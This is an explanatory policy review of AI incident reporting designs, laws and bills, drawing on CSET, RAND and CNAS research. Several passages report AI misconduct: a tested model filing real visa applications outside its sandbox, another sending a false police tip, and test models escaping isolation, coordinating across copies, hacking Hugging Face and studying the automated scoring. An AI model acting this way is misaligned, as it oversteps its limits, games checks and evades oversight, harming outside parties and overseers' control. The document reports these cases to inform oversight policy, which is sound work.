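# CSET and US Think-Tank Research on Designing AI Incident Reporting Regimes

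## What AI incident reporting is and what the law now requires

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body, usually a government agency, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Healthcare, aviation, manufacturing and food safety already rely on similar reports. Dixon and Frase (2024) explain in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that these reports help investigators trace the root cause of a failure, analysts see trends that no single case would show, and policymakers write rules to prevent a recurrence. Dixon and Frase count only reports that reach someone independent, which excludes entries in a company's internal bug tracker and complaints in its support inbox.

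Four research organisations have proposed designs for AI incident reporting. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published Dixon and Frase's paper, is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. RAND is an American non-profit that has advised the US government since the 1940s. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and national security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British organisation that studies extreme risks and keeps its own collection of AI incidents.

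### Incidents, near misses and hazards

CSET follows the OECD in defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because someone stepped in. A hazard is an unsafe condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet produced an event.

A self-driving car that runs a stop sign and hits a cyclist has caused an incident. If the car runs the sign at an empty junction (CSET's example), that is a near miss. If engineers discover before release that a software flaw would make the car misread stop signs at dusk, the flaw is a hazard.

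Real cases are harder to classify. In mid-2023 volunteers logged the case of "Tessa", a chatbot that a US eating-disorder charity took offline after the chatbot reportedly gave bad dietary advice. Dixon and Frase list the case as an incident, but they write only that the advice *could* harm people. Under the OECD wording, it is a near miss unless somebody followed the advice.

US agencies have since added a category that does not depend on harm at all. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency, defines a "control incident". This is an occurrence in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. (The guidance calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's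 term.)

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. This is probably a near miss under the OECD wording, but it looks like an incident under the federal wording, where the test is whether the agent crossed its operator's boundary. It would not have been a control incident if an outsider had steered the model with planted instructions.

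### Who reports, and what happens besides reporting

CSET proposes using three kinds of AI incident reporting together. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and they may face penalties if they do not. Under voluntary reporting, published guidelines encourage organisations and professionals to report incidents. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdogs.

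Incident reporting is distinct from incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also separates reporting from information sharing. A report is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. In the October guidance, reporting is the last of five stages, after preparing, detecting, responding and recovering.

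Federal planning has so far leaned towards incident response. In a passage of the AI Action Plan quoted by Raunak and Cihon in *AI Incident Management* (2026), the administration asks government to incorporate AI into existing incident response doctrine. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists updated response guidelines among the next tasks, along with work on evidence collection and information sharing.

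### The public databases

Most publicly available information about AI incidents has come through citizen reporting. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, accepts submissions of media reports, which editors review before publication. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, or about five per incident. AIAAIC, a repository of AI and algorithmic "incidents and controversies" that began in 2019, also works from media reports and had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to identify likely cases in news from around the world.

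All three collections draw on news stories, which can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but seldom contain the model version, operator's settings or logs that an investigator would need to find the cause. Counts are also hard to interpret, because some unknown part of the AI Incident Database's rapid growth since 2010 presumably reflects growing press interest. Researchers cannot simply pool the collections either. Dixon and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define harm differently and record different facts about each case.

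Some incidents also never reach the press. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes the best-known recent incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI apparently did not know until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly. Hugging Face was an outside victim with a reason to speak, but an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally, and no news-based database could have recorded those.

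### The laws in force

Several governments have moved beyond voluntary disclosure. The table sets out the main binding duties that they have enacted.

| Law | Who must report | What | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
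| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above the lowest grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority |
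| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | A state oversight office |

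The EU defines "serious incident" broadly, covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73, the wider of the two European reporting duties, binds the providers of those systems, so in practice it is mostly on hold until then. The other duty, on general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025.

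China has the shortest deadlines, but the measures in the table, in force since November 2025, cover AI failures only when they are also cybersecurity incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Neither is a general law on AI incidents as the OECD defines them.

California's law has applied since January 2026 and covers less than its name for a reportable incident suggests. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if death or bodily injury results. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises also counts. The only other trigger is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face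 intrusion injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under the deception trigger, and lawyers could argue either way. The statute, in the copy that CounselStack hosts, exempts reports from California's public records law but lets state officials pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Apart from Article 55, which sets no fixed number of days, these deadlines start when the developer learns of the event, so they don't limit how long detection can take. Hoefer recounts another Anthropic case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule would barely have changed that timeline, since most of the delay came before the company noticed.

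### The federal position in the United States

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI developers in general to report incidents. Some sector rules do cover AI. For instance, the road safety regulator orders companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Developers of advanced models face political pressure from the federal government rather than a legal requirement to report.

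The pressure grew over a few weeks. In late September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as keeping the country on a self-regulatory course. President Trump then named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). After the visa episode, the task force told companies to report and remedy rogue behaviour immediately. Gold, in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

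At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to build a reporting system for the labs. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The joint guidance, published the next day, opens channels for reporting control incidents and near misses, but all ten of its practices are voluntary, including the ninth, "Notify Government".

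By November the emphasis had shifted from warnings to incentives to report. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could detail attacks without fear of legal consequences. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, goes further, reporting that the task force urged agencies to limit enforcement for 12 months or more so that AI companies would come forward. That claim comes from a single unnamed official, so the Reuters account is safer to rely on.

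There is also some doubt about who would receive the reports. NIST's centre for evaluating advanced AI, which the administration renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, co-wrote the guidance. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Dixon and Frase built their definition of reporting around the recipient's independence.

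### Bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026, would create a federal duty. Within 180 days of enactment the Secretary of Commerce would set thresholds, by capability or otherwise, that determine which models and developers the law covers. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that any of the following has occurred:

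- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model trying to move weights out on its own
- capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate AI research, where the developer sees serious security implications
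- capabilities that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a near miss on any of these that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety

The Secretary could add to the list by rulemaking, and would have to require faster reports where serious harm is imminent or under way.

Three of these items are capabilities rather than events. Under the definitions above they are hazards, so the bill covers more than its name suggests. Its treatment of near misses is oddly narrow, because a close call counts only if luck, a third party or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. Companies don't have to report cases where a safeguard worked. This spares them a lot of paperwork, but it loses evidence about which safeguards catch which problems. Hoefer lists such evidence among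 the main things people could learn from a body of reports.

The bill also addresses a problem that Hoefer raises, which is that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a company's candid report of what failed, and of when it knew, against it. Under the bill, courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use its contents to regulate that developer or bring enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a security risk. Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The developer would still be liable for the underlying event if someone could prove the case from independent information. Failure to report could cost up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation a separate offence.

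CNAS backs mandatory reporting and points to the bill as a way to fill the gap. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed the bill as H.R. 9477, with one sponsor, no amendments and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills got further, clearing committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

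Two other House bills take different approaches. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a purely voluntary programme, in which NIST would collect reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures in a national database. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports, although Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* presents it mainly as a measure on audits and transparency. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a reporting trigger close to California's, but lists loss of control without mentioning death or injury. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's confidential channel would accept submissions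 from "a frontier developer or member of the public", whereas Moran's bill has no channel for the public. The commentary also notes that the act would override state rules on incident reporting, including laws in California, New York and Illinois.

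## CSET's case for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

Most of the reporting systems that Dixon and Frase reviewed in 2024 use one or two of the three channels, and Dixon and Frase argue that each channel alone leaves a gap. Voluntary schemes collect too few reports because companies with no duty to report have little reason to do so. A legal duty covers only events that fit the law's definitions, which legislators write before anyone knows what new kinds of failure will occur. Members of the public see AI systems in ordinary use, which developers' controlled tests don't cover, but they can't see the model or its logs. If the channels were combined, the law would require reports of incidents that legislators can define, voluntary reporting would cover incidents outside the law, and a public portal would collect reports of harms that nobody had thought to ask about.

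Dixon and Frase also expect that if each US agency designs its own AI incident form, nobody will be able to combine the data nationally, as has happened with hospital reporting. The National Quality Forum, an American non-profit, publishes a standard list of serious hospital events. More than half the states have based mandatory reporting on it, but some copied the list exactly, others added or removed events, and others wrote their own, so nobody can add the states' figures into a national total. This seems the safer of their two arguments because it doesn't depend on whether reporting reduces harm, and the two main public AI incident databases already show the problem.

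### The four recommendations

Dixon and Frase want this hybrid regime to be "federated", with one central authority setting minimum requirements that other agencies and bodies adapt. A health regulator, for example, could add rules on patient privacy but would still collect the common information. Collecting common information depends on a standard classification of AI incidents and harms, which they recommend next.

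Dixon and Frase also propose an independent investigation agency modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates significant accidents in aviation, shipping, rail and other transport. The NTSB identifies causes and issues recommendations but cannot force anyone to adopt them. On American roads, a separate regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can set and enforce safety standards. Like the NTSB, the AI agency would recommend rules. They add that developers should have to build systems in ways that support an investigation.

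Dixon and Frase's last proposal is to capture data automatically, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A recorder for AI might save a snapshot of the model's technical data and its surroundings at the time of an incident. They acknowledge that companies would worry about trade secrets and security, and they treat the recorder as an idea to explore rather than a finished design.

### The hospital evidence

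The paper cites figures from New York, which has required hospitals to report adverse events since 1985. The state's current system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 from the state. The figures come from *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, by Flink, Chevalier and colleagues.

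The two systems counted different events. According to *Sentinel Events*, hospitals did not have to tell the Joint Commission about unsuccessful suicide attempts, or about medication errors that caused neither death nor major permanent loss of function. New York counted attempted suicides that caused serious injury, as well as many ordinary complications, such as blood clots and wound infections. The New York State Department of Health's *New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System Report* gives 30,416 reports for 2002 alone, so the 11,028 must be a subset. If it is the most serious subset, the comparison is fairer than it first looks, but different definitions still account for some unknown part of the gap.

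The same state report probably has the most useful evidence for anyone designing an AI regime, and it shows how little a legal duty achieves alone. Officials used discharge records from a group of hospitals to find patients whose diagnoses suggested a reportable complication, then had nurses check the charts. For the first five months of 2001, the hospitals had reported 32 of 148 reportable cases, or 22%. The state then told the hospitals what it had found and directed them to fix their procedures and look for missing cases. For the rest of the year, they reported 172 of 219, or 79%. These hospitals were in a funded safety project and knew the state was watching, so 79% is probably better than an ordinary audit would achieve.

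Under-reporting also varied by region. In 2004 New York City hospitals filed 953 reports per 100,000 discharges, compared with 1,745 in the Finger Lakes region, and the New York State Department of Health thought that incomplete reporting explained most of the regional differences. The city's comptroller was still criticising the low numbers in Thompson (2009), *The High Costs of Weak Compliance*.

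New York could run this check because it had a separate record of every hospital stay. An AI regulator has no equivalent record of everything deployed models have done. Automatic data capture therefore matters more than its place at the end of CSET's recommendations suggests, because without logs that an outsider can inspect, a regulator could not tell 22% compliance from 79%.

Dixon and Frase also compare 103 "registered providers" in a voluntary federal patient-safety programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals, calling the first number a tiny fraction of the second. But their source for the 103 is a list of patient safety organisations, which apparently collect reports from hospitals. One organisation can serve many hospitals, so the fraction doesn't show how many hospitals take part. The federal agency itself provides better evidence by acknowledging that its database "does not contain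 a representative sample of patient safety concerns".

### Does more reporting mean less harm?

Dixon and Frase again use New York as evidence that reports lead to improvement. The state issued new surgical protocols in 2001 after analysing reports of procedures on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. This is one year's change with no comparison group, and a drop of eight could easily be chance when the numbers are this small.

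Later data are less encouraging. *The New York Model*, by Faltz, Morley and colleagues, reported 9 such operating-room cases in 2003, 21 in 2004 and 22 in 2005, and concluded that the data had "not yet demonstrated a reduction". Its 2003 figure differs from CSET's 17, presumably because the cases were counted differently. Flink and Dameron co-wrote both this paper and the one that CSET relied on.

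The reports still helped explain why errors happened, which is the main thing CSET wants from them. Faltz and colleagues describe how a state panel studied 254 of the hospitals' own root-cause analyses and found recurring problems, including poor communication, missing scans and skipped checks before surgery. The panel then wrote a more detailed protocol, which became the state standard in March 2007. This doesn't show that the explanations made patients safer, and report counts are a bad way to find out because they rise when hospitals get better at noticing errors.

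### Road crashes

The road-crash comparison has similar problems. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. Dixon and Frase say the agency recorded 522 such crashes between July 2021 and May 2023.

The 42 are crashes that the regulator chose to investigate, while the 522 are crashes that companies had to report, across a wider range of vehicles. More of those vehicles were also on the road by then. The dates also look wrong, because Dixon and Frase cite two NHTSA summaries from June 2022, which cannot cover crashes up to May 2023. The 522 probably accumulated in less than a year, which would make the rise steeper, but the two numbers still aren't comparable. Still, the order gave the regulator hundreds of crash records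 in a short time, and companies seem unlikely to have volunteered most of them.

The paper also draws evidence from cybersecurity, where organisations struggled to share information about threats voluntarily, partly because they were unsure what they could legally share. US authorities responded with mandates. A 2022 law, for instance, provides for critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The mandates show that policymakers had lost faith in purely voluntary sharing, but most were too new for Dixon and Frase to judge whether they worked.

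### The aviation counterexample

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report unsafe events and hazards to a voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the scheme instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. A critic of CSET could argue that voluntary schemes collect few reports when they offer people nothing for reporting, and that the remedy is better protection for those who report rather than mandatory reporting.

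Dixon and Frase describe the aviation system in two sentences and don't return to it when they argue that voluntary systems produce few reports. Their text suggests two ways to reconcile that argument with the aviation example. The law also requires reports of significant aviation accidents to the NTSB, so aviation is a hybrid system whose voluntary scheme collects reports that the mandatory one would miss. They also attribute low voluntary reporting to a lack of incentives, which is consistent with aviation's success.

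Hospital research points the same way. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* describes staff reporting near misses and adverse events widely through voluntary systems inside hospitals, most of them minor, while the mandatory national system dealt only with deaths. (CSET would not count the internal reports, since they don't go to an independent body.)

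Aviation is a good argument against relying on mandates alone, but CSET doesn't propose doing that. However, Dixon and Frase propose no aviation-style protection for people who report AI incidents, and without it the voluntary part of their regime may collect as little as the schemes they criticise.

### The January 2025 template

In *AI Incidents* (CSET, January 2025), Dixon and Frase set out what a mandatory report should contain. They drew its fields from twelve AI databases and documents and from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporters would get the same form with optional fields, and the public could use a shorter version covering what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances.

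The table fills in the nine components for a case that CSET uses in both papers. In May 2023 a fake AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. A financial news site reported it as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly before experts exposed the fake. CSET classifies the case as an incident. The other entries are illustrative and based on CSET's short account.

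| Component | What the report records | The Pentagon image |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, public interest, human rights or psychological | Economic; arguably public interest |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction; other factors, such as misuse or weak governance | Probably deliberate deception; no known malfunction |
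| Severity factors | Whether a remedy is possible, how acute the harm was, who bore it, how many people, how long, how often, and whether they could opt out | Brief; investors could not opt out; number affected and size of losses unknown |
| Technical information | Standard documents describing the system, the model and its training data | Blank: image generator unknown |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards | Image generation; social media and finance; May 2023; United States; safeguards unknown |
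| Entities and individuals | The AI's provider, operator and deployer; those affected, and whether they used the system | Creator and provider unknown; investors, mostly non-users |
| Incident response | Steps taken to limit or end the harm | Experts exposed the fake |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using UNESCO or OECD tools | Not done |

The blanks matter because the public databases already lack the same information. Only the generator's provider could supply the technical documents, and it may never have learned that its product made the image. The news site and the social media companies knew about the harm but not the model. If only developers had been required to report, there would probably have been no report, so this case supports CSET's argument for a citizen channel. A citizen's report would still have left the same fields blank. An investigation agency could try to fill them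 later, which is one reason CSET repeats its call for one.

### Why near misses are compulsory and hazards are not

The OECD treats near misses as a kind of hazard. CSET separates the two, and would make reporting mandatory for incidents and near misses but suggests voluntary reporting for hazards. It reasons that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome, and can also reveal what prevented the harm. It argues that including broader issues and risks could flood the system with less urgent reports.

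CSET also notes that near misses often make up most reports in healthcare, so requiring them could cause a flood of reports. But for the most advanced models, a government would want to hear about some hazards early. Under CSET's design, a developer that discovers its model can help with weapons development could choose not to report it, whereas Representative Moran's bill would require it to report. CSET's line between mandatory and voluntary reporting works better for a chatbot or a car than for a model whose first serious incident might be very bad.

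### What the template leaves open

The form lists severity factors but has no scale for combining them. CSET explicitly leaves such a scale to later work, but points to the 0-to-10 score that cybersecurity specialists use for software vulnerabilities. The MIT Risk Repository has since included a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") in its *AI Incident Tracker*, adding measurable criteria to an earlier CSET classification of harms.

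CSET also sets no threshold for how much harm triggers the duty to report, no deadline, and no rule for which company must file when several are involved. Regulators would have to settle these before anyone could comply. They would also need to agree on basic terms, since The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) still describes definitions of AI incidents as inconsistent and unclear.

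### What the October 2025 report changes

CSET returned to the subject with Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which asks how AI systems come to cause harm in practice. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, as with apps built to make fake nude images
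- misuse of a system that its developer did not intend for harm
- attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards

The others are unintentional:

- AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions or biased output
- failures of human oversight, where people who should catch the system's mistakes don't
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has deployed it

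AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other factor. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm, because public accounts didn't identify the system well enough. The Pentagon image presents the same difficulty. Those 48 incidents are probably CSET's best evidence for making technical information compulsory, since they show that press-based records would leave a policymaker unsure whether to act against the developer or the user in about a quarter of the sample.

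The report also suggests changing the template's mechanism field, which has only "technical factors" and "other factors". Hoffmann's six categories would give more detail about what to fix. In one British case, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas. A form that recorded only a technical fault would omit the reviewers' role.

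Integration harm is harder to capture on any incident form. Chicago's police adopted a gunfire-detection system in 2016, and a 2024 evaluation found that the extra callouts had slowed officers' responses to emergency calls. No single slow response would have looked like an AI incident, and finding the pattern took a study of several years of data. Hoffmann accepts that some harms from AI never appear as separate incidents, so even a complete hybrid regime would also need this kind of research.

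Hoffmann's most contentious conclusion is that a model's capabilities, which policymakers often approximate by the computing power used to train it, only weakly predict harm. Many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. If this conclusion is right, laws with a computing threshold, like California's, will miss most of the harm that people now experience. But the sample comes from press reports and doesn't show how often each kind of system is used, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm for simple or advanced models. It also provides little evidence about rare, very severe failures, which are the main reason legislators chose computing thresholds.

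## What RAND, CNAS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience propose

CSET would legally require the reports it considers most important. Other researchers would encourage reporting rather than require it. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a national hub where companies, researchers and members of the public could report incidents and hazards. NIST would probably run the hub, much as NASA runs aviation's voluntary scheme, because NIST sets standards but doesn't enforce rules.

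The hub's main attraction is confidentiality, since contributors could reveal their identity to its staff alone. The form would require very little information. Contributors who let the hub circulate a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. This could work well for hazards, such as a dangerous capability that a developer finds before release. The developer has harmed nobody and may prefer to stay quiet, and officials would struggle to prove what it had seen in its own tests.

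But the hub's promise of confidentiality is weaker than that of aviation's reporting system. Hub staff could pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and the proposal does not specify the steps that would limit retribution. The hub offers companies only goodwill with enforcement agencies, whereas aviation's system waives penalties. The cost estimate of $10–25 million a year is rough. Croxton and colleagues tie its upper end to the budget of a mandatory cyber-reporting programme, which was $73.9 million.

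### RAND's study of nine industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) ask which design suits which purpose rather than recommending a single system. They used a literature review to derive seven choices that any reporting system involves, then classified existing US systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table lists the seven choices and applies them to the voluntary hub.

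| Design choice | Options | The voluntary hub |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; accountability for harm | Mostly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Almost anyone, to NIST |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; hazard exposed to the outside world; near miss; harm | All four |
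| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Sharing and some disclosure |

The policy goal constrains most other choices. People describe their own mistakes more freely when they won't be punished, but holding a company accountable requires identifying it and usually penalizing it. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both goals are rare, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

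This is also the main consideration in choosing who receives the reports. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports because they can act on them. Agencies without enforcement powers tend to be trusted more and to run schemes meant for learning. Regulators can also have a reason not to ask for reports, since a long list of incidents in their industry makes them look bad.

Anonymity can reduce the fear of reprisal, a main reason that individuals don't report, though that fear persists even in anonymous schemes. Anonymous reports are also harder to check, and investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. Wei and Heim therefore see a stronger case for anonymity when the reporter is an employee or a member of the public than when it is a company. Most mandatory systems for companies record who reported.

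Legal protection matters to both groups. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though what they would actually do may differ. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that firms may keep fewer records if they expect litigants to use them, so a badly designed mandate could leave investigators with less to examine.

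A neutral host and confidentiality are not enough to make a voluntary reporting scheme succeed. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its scheme on aviation's and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Because railroads vary a lot in size, the company count may understate how many workers the scheme covered. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI scheme could have the same problem. AI developers compete hard, guard technical details and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

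Wei and Heim also cite better evidence than CSET does that mandatory reporting can reduce harm. Kesari (2023) found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of these laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies kept quiet even when thieves had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw data-breach complaints fall by 13.1%. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, but this is a much larger body of evidence than a one-year change in surgical errors at New York hospitals.

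RAND's study differs from CSET's template mainly on near misses. CSET would require companies to report them, but in the nine industries mandates usually cover severe harm, and near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, which supports CSET's concern about volume. Wei and Heim don't rule out a mandate for near misses, but they describe a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own.

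On citizen reporting, they cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products. Of these, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A public portal would therefore probably miss most complaints about AI unless companies also had to collect them and pass on the serious ones.

Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, and they studied only American systems. They also left out technical methods for detecting AI incidents. This omission matters much more for AI than for most of the industries they studied, where people usually notice a derailment or a crash.

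### CNAS's fallback mandate and review board

CNAS researchers initially treated a mandate as a fallback. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers proposed that the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. Under the voluntary arrangements, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that federal evaluators helped them find weaknesses that users could exploit to get around their models' safeguards. Companies might offer less of this access if the law required it.

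It is hard to know when voluntary reporting has failed, because the clearest sign would be reports that never arrive. Egan and colleagues partly address this by asking Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, who could reveal what a company had left out. The most obvious legal basis for the fallback was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, but the act's authorisation lapsed in September 2025 and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November.

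Egan and colleagues also proposed an AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents. They modelled it on the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered the creation of that board in 2021, and it had up to 20 members from federal agencies and technology companies.

The cyber board's best-known case shows why they wanted a successor. In 2023 Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud service and read US government email. That September Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause, which might have stood without an outside investigation. The board's report in April 2024 found that a series of avoidable errors had let the hackers in and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

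The board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it had no power to compel companies to share information. Companies became reluctant to cooperate when it began to investigate Chinese intrusions into telecoms networks. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

The proposed AI board would have subpoena power but would offer liability protections to encourage companies to cooperate. Its members would work full-time so it could run several investigations at once. It would follow published criteria for choosing which incidents to investigate and for appointing members, and would disclose as much as it could without exposing classified or proprietary details.

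The CNAS board is close to the independent investigation agency that CSET wants, but its membership could create conflicts of interest. It would draw members from the private sector as well as government. Very few companies build the most advanced models, so members with relevant experience would often investigate a former employer or its competitor.

### What OpenAI did not know

In a July 2026 CNAS commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan call for mandatory incident reporting that covers models a company uses only internally. CNAS takes no institutional positions, but Egan also co-wrote the 2025 report, which treated a mandate as a fallback. She and Scanlon warn that internal incidents may stay hidden, and point out that one of the models involved in the intrusion was more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

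The companies have since published more detail about the break-in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the cybersecurity test, and many copies of the models found ways to exchange messages although they were supposed to work separately. About 700 copies took part in the attack. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that most of the effort went into learning how the automated scoring worked, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The models already had a way to produce answers, and knowing how the scoring worked would help them make those answers look legitimate. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the test.

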